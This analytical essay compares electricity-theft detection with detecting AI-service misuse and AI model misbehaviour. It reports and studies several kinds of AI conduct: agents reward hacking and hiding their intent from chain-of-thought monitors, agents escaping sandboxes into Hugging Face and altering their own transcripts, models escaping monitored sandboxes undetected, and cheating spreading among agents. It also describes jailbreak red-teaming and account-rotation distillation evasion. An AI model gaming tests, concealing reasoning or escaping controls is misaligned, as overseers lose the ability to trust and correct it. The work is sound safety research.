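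Excluding every unusual household from retraining biases the detector towards a narrower range of normal use, so it flags more honest customers. Kloft and Laskov show that exclusion also helps an attacker. As the attacker's records shift the centre of what the detector treats as normal, it starts rejecting honest records, which leaves fewer of them to pull the centre back.

Their remedy is to limit false alarms. If the detector flags more than a set share of honest records, the operator restores a safe earlier version and pauses updating. The centre can then move only slightly further than it could if the detector accepted every honest record. With 2% of the data poisoned and a false alarm limit of 1%, the centre can move by at most 3% of the radius on average, compared with 2% if every honest record were accepted.

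An electricity company could approximate this with customers whom random inspections had found honest. The 1,000 random visits in the example would provide about 980 of these customers, and the detector would normally score around 13 of them above its cut-off. If an updated version scored 40 above it, the company could go back to the previous version while it investigated the cause. The cause might be poisoning, but it might also be a cold winter or a price shock, in which case the old version would be no better.

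Before it uses an updating scheme, the company can test it on past data in date order. It trains the detector on what it knew at the end of one month, scores the next month, adds the labels that had arrived by then, and repeats. If the test used a theft's eventual label from the month the theft began, the detector would have information that the company didn't have yet. To test for gradual theft, which a single-month test would miss, the company can also insert slowly falling readings into honest customers' records and measure the largest loss that goes unnoticed while the detector keeps updating.

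### Adaptive detectors and how researchers tested them

Several research groups have proposed theft detectors that update themselves. *Evaluation of Online Machine Learning Algorithms for Electricity Theft Detection* (Alkhresheh, Al-Tarawneh and Alnawayseh, 2022) compared seven methods that learn from one record at a time. The dataset had 560,640 records from 16 types of customer, such as hospitals, hotels and apartments. About 41% of the records were simulated thefts, generated with the usual six formulas.

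One of the methods directly addresses the retraining dilemma by keeping a short-term memory for current behaviour and a long-term memory for older patterns, and removing examples that make the two inconsistent. A different method achieved the best results. It combines many decision trees and gives more weight to those that have been most accurate.

Alkhresheh and colleagues trained each method on the first 5,000 records. Each method then classified the remaining records one at a time, learning the correct label immediately after each. No electricity company gets labels that quickly or for every record. If the records were in date order and labels took six months to arrive, half the year's data would pass before the first label, and most customers would never get one. The simulated thieves also didn't respond to the detector, so the test measures how well the methods learn from a stream of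 correct labels, but not how well they resist poisoning.

Althobaiti, Rotsos and Marnerides (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids Using Self-Learning*, developed a detector for homes that both use and generate electricity. It updates as readings arrive and tries to distinguish theft from misconfigured equipment. The researchers combined measurements from real solar installations with public weather data and reported high accuracy and precision.

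The weather data are a promising addition because a thief can't change them. If a household's panels appear to generate a lot of power on a dark day, the weather data provide evidence that doesn't depend on the household's past readings. They are less helpful for detecting hidden consumption, because consumption depends more on what people do at home.

Transformer meters can serve a similar purpose. Jokar and colleagues (2016) used them to find areas where theft was likely, and then looked for suspicious customers within those areas. A household that buys a more efficient heater uses less electricity, but the transformer supplies less too, so no gap appears between the transformer's reading and the customers' total. In a test on data from 5,000 customers, using both transformer and customer readings made the detector more robust to honest changes. The company can also use the transformer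 meter to notice a customer who gradually steals more, because the unexplained loss grows even if each of the customer's monthly readings looks normal next to the last.

### Hit rates over several years

The published accounts of the Spanish and Indonesian systems don't show how hit rates changed from year to year. Coma-Puig and Carmona's account covers five years of work at Naturgy but gives only the best results, and the West Java trial was a single campaign. Britain's yearly counts of confirmed thefts don't show this either, because they aren't hit rates.

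When a company runs many campaigns, its best result is a poor guide to its typical one. Naturgy has been able to produce more than ten campaigns a month. If a company ran 120 campaigns in a year, each with 100 visits and a true hit rate of 20%, the best campaign would probably reach about 30% by chance.

A useful series would give each year's hit rate, number of visits, random inspection results and independent total. It would also count repeat offenders separately.

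Companies that have kept their old models can recover some of this history by using the models from one, two and three years ago to score this year's inspected customers on their records from before the visits. If the older models rank the thieves much lower than the current one does, the company knows roughly how fast its detectors degrade. The comparison favours the current model if the company used that model to choose whom to inspect, so random inspections would again be the fairest test.

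## What carries over to detecting misuse of AI services

A utility reads the meter after the customer has used the power, whereas an AI company can check every request before answering it and refuse suspicious ones. But people who misuse the service then learn immediately whether they have got past its detectors.

### How AI companies look for misuse

Most requests first pass through a classifier, a model that reads a prompt or an answer and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a set of rules, called a "constitution", for acceptable and forbidden content. A language model generates examples from the rules, and the developers train the classifiers on these examples. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past the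 safeguards on most harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it calculates a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these into a probability of harm,

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

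State Grid's data has labels for thieves but no dates for their thefts. Training a probe raises a similar problem, because the label for an AI exchange covers the whole exchange, although the harmful part may begin halfway through. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, gave the most weight to the passages it scored as most harmful. This lets the probe treat a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange is labeled harmful.

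Some misuse is visible only across many accounts. One example is distillation, in which developers train one model on another model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits rivals from covertly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. The prompt is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic looks for such repetition and for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods.

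Human investigators take on the most serious cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic later analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or investigators had found these accounts. OpenAI often bans accounts in clusters, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two clusters that probably originated in China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools.

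These reports are a poor basis for judging a detector. We can't calculate its precision from the number of bans without also knowing how many accounts investigators checked and cleared. Maharashtra's count of detected thefts has the same limitation. The published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones.

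### Refusal rates, costs and red-team tests

Cunningham and colleagues give much better evidence about classifiers. They compared four systems by having red-teamers, who attack safeguards to test them, look for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

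| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Real queries refused | High-risk flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

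The last two systems are cascades, in which a cheap detector reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap detector costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* *c*₂.

In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about 43% as much as using the larger classifier on everything. The final system's probe is almost free and passed on 5.5%, so that system cost about an eighth as much as the first cascade. The original 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the first system in the table added about as much, the final one adds less than 1%.

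The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment starting on 1 December 2025, in which it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals among 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of single queries. If refusals were independent, a conversation of ten queries would have a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal at the newer rate. The fall from 0.073% to 0.050% in the table is a fairer comparison. The final system also refused more queries than the cascade before it.

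Red-teamers found too few flaws to rank the systems by robustness with much confidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the first cascade's rate, they would find one or none about half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the red-teamers' questions and rewards partway through the series. The evidence does support the conclusion that the final system uses far less compute and is not obviously weaker.

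Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that probes work well alongside text classifiers, in this case for detecting cyber misuse. But both kinds of detector had trouble when the inputs differed from their training data, an example of covariate shift. The study covers only users' inputs, and many of its results were too uncertain to show which design was best.

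### Users who came back after bans

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They bought access through resellers whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests, which collect a model's outputs to train another model, with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

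Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't examine the account data behind its claims. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. Anthropic's claims have some support from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions too, according to Just Security.

The later cases show more clearly how users responded to enforcement. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned these, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, a more capable model with stronger safeguards. It gave up when the safeguards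 spoiled its results, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged these to be less protected.

Zhipu's move resembles a British electricity customer switching supplier under suspicion. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but at least some of the activity continued elsewhere.

Electricity thieves may wait months to find out whether a method works, but an AI user finds out in seconds. Anthropic describes one company that tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A detector that blocked 99.9% of 12,000 attempts would still miss about 12, and an evader needs only one that can be repeated. Failed attempts leave a record, though, so the service can look for accounts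 that keep probing it.

Bans are also a weak penalty. Suppose a misuser gains $10 a day from an account and can replace it for $20. By the formula used earlier for electricity penalties, the company would have to catch half of these accounts every day to make the misuse unprofitable. Identity checks make accounts more expensive to replace. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations.

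Some misusers use someone else's account instead of opening their own. Anthropic found that criminals had used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's good history then helps the attacker avoid detection, much as an electricity thief benefits when the meter still reports a familiar pattern of consumption.

### Base-rate arithmetic

AI companies have published some of the figures needed for this arithmetic, but apparently not the most important one, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. If *b* is that base rate, *r* is recall and *k* is the share of exchanges that the system refuses,

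precision = *rb* / *k*.

Recall can't exceed 100%, so precision can't exceed *b* / *k*, where *b* is the share of exchanges that are harmful and *k* is the share that are refused. If 0.05% of exchanges are refused and one in 10,000 is harmful, at most 20% of refusals are correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful, at most 2% are correct.

A company can accept such low precision for refusals because an honest user loses only an answer and may get it by rephrasing the question. It can't ban people on the same evidence. Someone who sends 20 queries a day, or 7,300 a year, could expect three or four refusals a year at this rate without doing anything wrong. A rule that banned anyone after three refusals would remove many heavy users, just as a rule based on single suspicious days would accuse many honest electricity customers.

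An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. If 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology and all the refusals fall on them, a system with an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would refuse 5% of these queries. A company could publish separate refusal rates for researchers and other groups whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

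### Random review and privacy

Random review would work the same way as random inspection, but harmful exchanges are probably much rarer than electricity thefts. In the earlier example, 1,000 random inspections found 20 thieves. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read two million random exchanges to find 20.

Concentrating on higher scores doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The probe passes 550,000 to the classifier, which never reads the other 9.45 million. If reviewers read 10,000 of those and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on harmful exchanges getting through is still about 2,800 a day. The sample would rule out a huge failure but couldn't show whether the probe was catching most of the 100. To bring the upper limit down to 100, reviewers would have to read more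 than 280,000 exchanges and find nothing harmful.

A larger AI model could read that many and send the doubtful ones to people. A different kind of detector from the one under test would be better, because similar detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two text classifiers were more alike than those of a text classifier and the probe.

Even a human reviewer can't always tell whether a single exchange is misuse, because a request written for distillation may look like ordinary office work. Reviewing the whole account would often give a more reliable label.

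But reviewing a whole account intrudes further on privacy. Anthropic reports that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. The requests Anthropic examined contained working passwords from Chinese companies and surveillance records about a particular person. The people who wrote them believed they were using Moonshot's model, so they hadn't agreed to share anything with Anthropic. A random sample would mostly expose people who had done nothing suspicious.

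No AI company appears to have published an estimate of missed misuse based on random review. Anthropic has shown that it can draw a suitable sample. It selected 5,000 conversations at random for a 2025 study, but used them to measure refusals. A company could limit the intrusion on users' privacy by removing identifying details before anyone reads the sample, and by using the results in decisions about individual accounts only in the most serious cases.

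### No independent total

An electricity company can estimate its losses by subtracting billed energy from supplied energy. An AI company knows exactly how many exchanges it has served, but subtracting the ones it flagged leaves honest use and undetected misuse mixed together. The harm usually happens elsewhere, such as at a company whose systems an attacker has broken into, and the victim may never know AI was involved.

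There are partial substitutes, which work more like tip-offs than like a meter on a line. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. Other AI companies can report the same group's activity on their own services. A customer whose access key has been stolen may notice the charges, like the neighbour who complains about an inflated electricity bill.

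Even a company that catches every misused account may see only part of an operation. In another Russian influence campaign, people in Latin America apparently worked for a fake research centre without knowing who ran it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these workers, rather than AI, produced much of its published material. Anthropic found that a network of fake dating apps used other companies' models for some of its work. Adding up the companies' detections would count some operations several times and miss others.

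A lack of cases is hard to interpret without an independent total. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable in the period its September report covers. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but attackers may also have chosen other models or escaped notice. Researchers in Karachi could check whether theft had moved to neighbouring lines, but nobody can make the same check across all the AI services an attacker might use.

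### The largest undetected harm

The red-team tests are the closest published counterpart to the largest undetected loss. Testers can change their approach after a refusal and try again, and the tests measure how much useful detail the best attack obtains. This is much more informative than recall on a fixed set of harmful prompts.

In about 1,736 hours of such effort, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system that answered all eight questions at half the normal detail. The one high-risk flaw took about 30 hours to find. But as with neural networks for electricity theft, failing to find the worst attack doesn't prove that none exists. No participant in the reward programme found an attack on the earlier cascade that could answer every question in comparable detail, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

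Evading detection can also limit what a person gains from misusing an AI service, just as a careful thief still has to pay for some electricity. Cunningham and colleagues found that getting past an older system often made the model's answers worse, though how much worse varied greatly. A company therefore needs to measure the quality of the answers that get through as well as how often they do.

For distillation, the loss has a natural unit, the number of exchanges. If the company flags any account that exceeds *q* exchanges a day and the operator has *n* accounts, the most the operator can take without triggering that rule is

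*L* = *n* × *q* per day.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, the same volume would have required about 30,000 accounts. Such a limit makes distillation more expensive, but it can't cap the total unless the company also limits how many accounts one operator can obtain. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

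A large reduction in the number of exchanges collected might still leave a serious loss, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A useful test would be to give a red team a budget for accounts, let it collect as many exchanges as it could, and measure how much a model trained on them improved. Neither of Anthropic's two publications on distillation reports such a test.

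### Retraining on detected misuse

Anthropic uses its investigations to update its classifiers and probes. These updates have the same selection bias as a utility's retraining, because the new examples come from misuse that somebody detected. Red-teamers can add examples of misuse that hasn't happened yet or that the company hasn't found, but only of the kinds they think to try.

The constitutional classifiers have some protection against slow poisoning. Their developers generate training examples from written rules, so a user can't change the meaning of "harmless" by sending slightly more dangerous questions each month. For several of the systems, Cunningham and colleagues also set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of a fixed public collection of conversations. Like a fixed baseline for a household's consumption, that threshold doesn't drift with current users.

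However, it can become outdated in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like real traffic could improve future classifiers. Such data would help the classifiers recognise what honest users now ask, but if the company labelled all unflagged traffic harmless, it would also label as harmless the misuse its detectors had missed. Distillation traffic mixed with ordinary customers' requests is an obvious source of such errors. Detectors that learn what normal account behaviour looks like are probably more vulnerable to them than classifiers trained on written rules.

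Misuse detection is also subject to concept drift, as the signs of serious misuse change. Anthropic reports that technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require a skilled team. An investigator who still treated skill as a sign of a state-backed group would be relying on an outdated pattern.

Like utilities, AI companies can keep an old detector and review the cases that only it flags. Shadow deployment already lets them score the same traffic with several systems. They can't find these cases by comparing total refusal rates, because two systems could each refuse 0.05% of queries without refusing any of the same ones.

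When AI developers release a new model, they have to train and test another probe, which is work that a utility doesn't have. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so its inputs change with the model even if users behave the same way.

### Blocking requests and holding back models

Blocking a harmful answer denies the misuser what they wanted, so it can work even when a ban wouldn't deter them. Anthropic's newer classifiers check the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic has also made answers less useful for distillation by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version. Utilities can't reduce the usefulness of stolen electricity in this way, though they can make wires harder to tap.

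An AI company can also update the safeguards for every user of a hosted model at once, whereas replacing a country's meters takes years. A newly discovered evasion therefore works for less time. But everybody uses the same safeguards, so an evasion may work from thousands of accounts until the update arrives. A bad update would also affect everyone. If it raised the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.1% on a service with 10 million queries a day, the service would refuse another 5,000 queries daily.

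If the detectors aren't good enough, the company can withhold the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic, which he runs, had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

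The reasoning is consistent with judging a detector by the largest harm it fails to detect. A classifier with the same recall and refusal rate can allow more harm if the model behind it is more capable. But Amodei doesn't quantify the standard in his explanation, so outsiders can't tell how much better the classifiers must become before releases resume. They could judge the decision more easily if Anthropic published the refusal rate it would accept and the red-teaming results it required.

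The pause also does nothing about models already on sale. Zhipu moved to an older Claude model when Fable's safeguards hindered it, so if a company strengthens the safeguards only on its newest model, misusers may go back to the previous one.

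## What carries over to detecting misbehaviour by AI models

People who misuse an AI service decide how to respond to its detectors, but an AI model can come to evade a detector without deciding to, because the developer that monitors the model also trains it.

Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One well-studied kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work.

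### How training can favour what a detector misses

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the developer adds a detector and scores every flagged attempt zero, the agent learns to cheat less in the ways the detector catches and more in the ways it misses, because undetected cheating still scores well.

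Suppose cheating always passes the grader and honest work passes 60% of the time. The detector flags 90% of open cheating, where the agent writes down what it is about to do, and 10% of quiet cheating, where it doesn't. Open cheating then scores 0.1 on average, quiet cheating 0.9 and honest work 0.6. In the table, each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

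| Rounds of training | Open cheating | Quiet cheating | Attempts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | Almost none | 9% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost none | 42% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | Almost none | 98% | 10% | 10% |

After five rounds, flags have fallen by 95% but cheating has fallen by only 58%, so the drop in flags overstates the improvement. After ten rounds, cheating is twice as common as it was at the start, yet the detector flags less than a quarter as many attempts. Real training adjusts a model's weights gradually and may never produce cheating that the detector rarely flags, so the example shows only the direction in which training pushes a model.

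If honest work passes with probability *h* and the detector catches a share *d* of quiet cheating, quiet cheating spreads when

1 − *d* > *h*.

In this example, the detector would have to catch more than 40% of quiet cheating to stop it. If the tasks were fairer and honest work passed 95% of the time, the detector would be good enough as it is. The developer could instead subtract a penalty for each flagged attempt. A penalty of 3 would stop cheating that the detector catches 10% of the time, but cheating that it catches 1% of the time would need a penalty of 39. Electricity companies have the same difficulty deterring thieves whom their detectors miss.

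A weaker version of this selection happens in electricity theft. When crews catch the obvious thieves, the thieves who remain mostly have low scores, even if none of them changed their behaviour. But crews only remove thieves from the population, while training changes the model itself.

### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this reasoning and flag any plan to cheat. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a monitor on agents writing software. According to the summary in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), the monitor could detect reward hacking from the agents' reasoning. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating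 but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

Weaker pressure may do less damage. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Keeping the monitor's verdict out of training doesn't remove all the pressure. Vaid also cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that models learned to conceal reward hacking when the training penalised only their final actions. The concealment carried over to tasks the models hadn't seen. A developer could therefore follow a strict rule against grading reasoning and still end up with less informative reasoning.

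### Evidence of deliberate and trained evasion

A household in Karachi that takes its illegal hook off the power line before dawn knows that crews come in the daytime, but a model that has stopped writing about its cheating may not know anything similar about how it is monitored. It may also be writing less because it no longer needs written steps to do the task. Developers could run tests to tell these possibilities apart.

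| Test | If the model evades deliberately | If training favoured evasion | If the model needs less written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the same model that nobody is monitoring it | It misbehaves more | Little change | Little change |
| Train a copy without the detector's verdict | The copy may still evade | The copy evades much less | The copy writes just as little |
| Compare honest tasks of equal difficulty | It explains honest work more fully | It explains honest work more fully | It writes little about either |

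None of these tests is conclusive alone. A model may not believe that nobody is monitoring it, and training can also produce a model that thinks about monitors and avoids them on purpose.

The OpenAI study resembles the second test, since the change in behaviour followed a change in the training reward. An incident in July 2026 is closer to a thief's deliberate choice. Agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). No such scorer existed, so the agents were acting on a belief about being watched and not on any response from a detector, though earlier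 training could have given them the habit.

### How readable models' reasoning remains

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could therefore miss fairly difficult thinking, although skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning misbehaviour.

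The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when instructed, so it doesn't estimate how often they do so unprompted.

OpenAI has reached similar conclusions about its own models. The summary of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that OpenAI says it didn't intend this. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

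OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before further training, and models with certain changes in architecture, solved problems better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

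Like the spread of solar panels, this causes drift without any evasion, because greater ability makes innocent-looking reasoning a weaker sign of innocence.

### Monitors of internal activity

If models write down less of their thinking, developers can try to read the models' activations. The linear probes that companies use against misuse give only a score for something the developers chose in advance, but newer tools turn activations into sentences.

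*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's version works. One language model, *V*, turns a list of activations *a* into a written description. Another, *R*, estimates the activations from that description alone. The researchers trained the two together to make *R*(*V*(*a*)) as close as possible to *a*. Leaving something important out of the description makes the estimate worse, so *V* learns to write informative descriptions.

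Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A monitor that read only the model's words would have missed these. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, and a plausible description can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their cases with other methods.

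Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Monitoring what models write may therefore catch less.

Training pressure can also affect methods that read activations. If a developer penalised a model whenever the tool's translation of its activations mentioned cheating, training could favour activations that the tool translates as something harmless. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that two newly published probe systems addressed misuse but not models that learn to evade probes through reinforcement learning.

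### Few real incidents to learn from

Utilities in Brazil and Spain had hundreds of thousands of inspection results, while AI developers have only a handful of confirmed incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use, and UK AISI had an incident during its own testing. These incidents are also a skewed sample, because it includes only the ones somebody noticed.

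Developers fill the gap with staged cases. In a honeypot, researchers give a model an apparent chance to misbehave and see whether it does. Detectors trained on such cases face the same problem as theft detectors trained on the six formulas, because researchers can stage only the misbehaviour they think of. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots means much.

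OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes and passes cases to a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. With few incidents, even a high measured recall is imprecise. If a monitor caught nine out of ten incidents, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. Counting each agent separately would overstate the sample size, because hundreds of copies of one model that share a message board amount to little more than one case.

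Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time of the Hugging Face incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging evidence from a real case, but it is limited. If OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident, it was partly testing the monitor on a case it had learned from. The claim also doesn't include how many false alarms the team would have received that day.

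The records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. A detector trained on such transcripts would learn from labels that may be false, like those from a bribed inspector. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a second copy of every transcript where agents can't reach it.

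### Each new model is a new population

An electricity company's customers are mostly the same people from one year to the next, but when an AI developer replaces a model, everything the developer's monitors have to judge changes on the same day. All copies of the new model share the same weights, so if a monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour in one copy, it can miss it in every copy at once.

UK AISI compared monitoring across models by asking each one to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes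 that required the most complex actions.

The rise from 15% to 45% could have happened because models escaped more often, even if the monitor's recall didn't get worse. If the monitor always missed 70% of escapes, a model that escaped in 20% of attempts would escape unnoticed in 14%, and one that escaped in 64% would escape unnoticed in 45%. To measure recall, the institute would have to report what share of successful escapes the monitor flagged.

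The figures also exclude runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time. Unnoticed escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The version tested was a pre-release without its usual safeguards. The result is still a good reason to retest a monitor on each new model, because its record on the previous model is a poor guide to how much harm it will miss.

AI developers can run an old model through the same task thousands of times, which gives them an advantage over utilities, who can't replay last year's thefts. But developers can only do this if they have preserved the model. METR couldn't query the main model from the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

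### How cheating spreads among agents

Researchers have struggled to show whether electricity theft spreads between neighbours, because they can't choose who lives next to a thief. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and could choose which ones were exposed to cheating. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could accept the failure or report the test.

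When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, he planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

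The 44% and 2% figures could overstate the influence of neighbours if some problems tempted agents more than others. The problem clearly mattered, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence of cause. For example, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

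Detection alone didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They may have learned a working method from it even though the reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from honest agents helped more, particularly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

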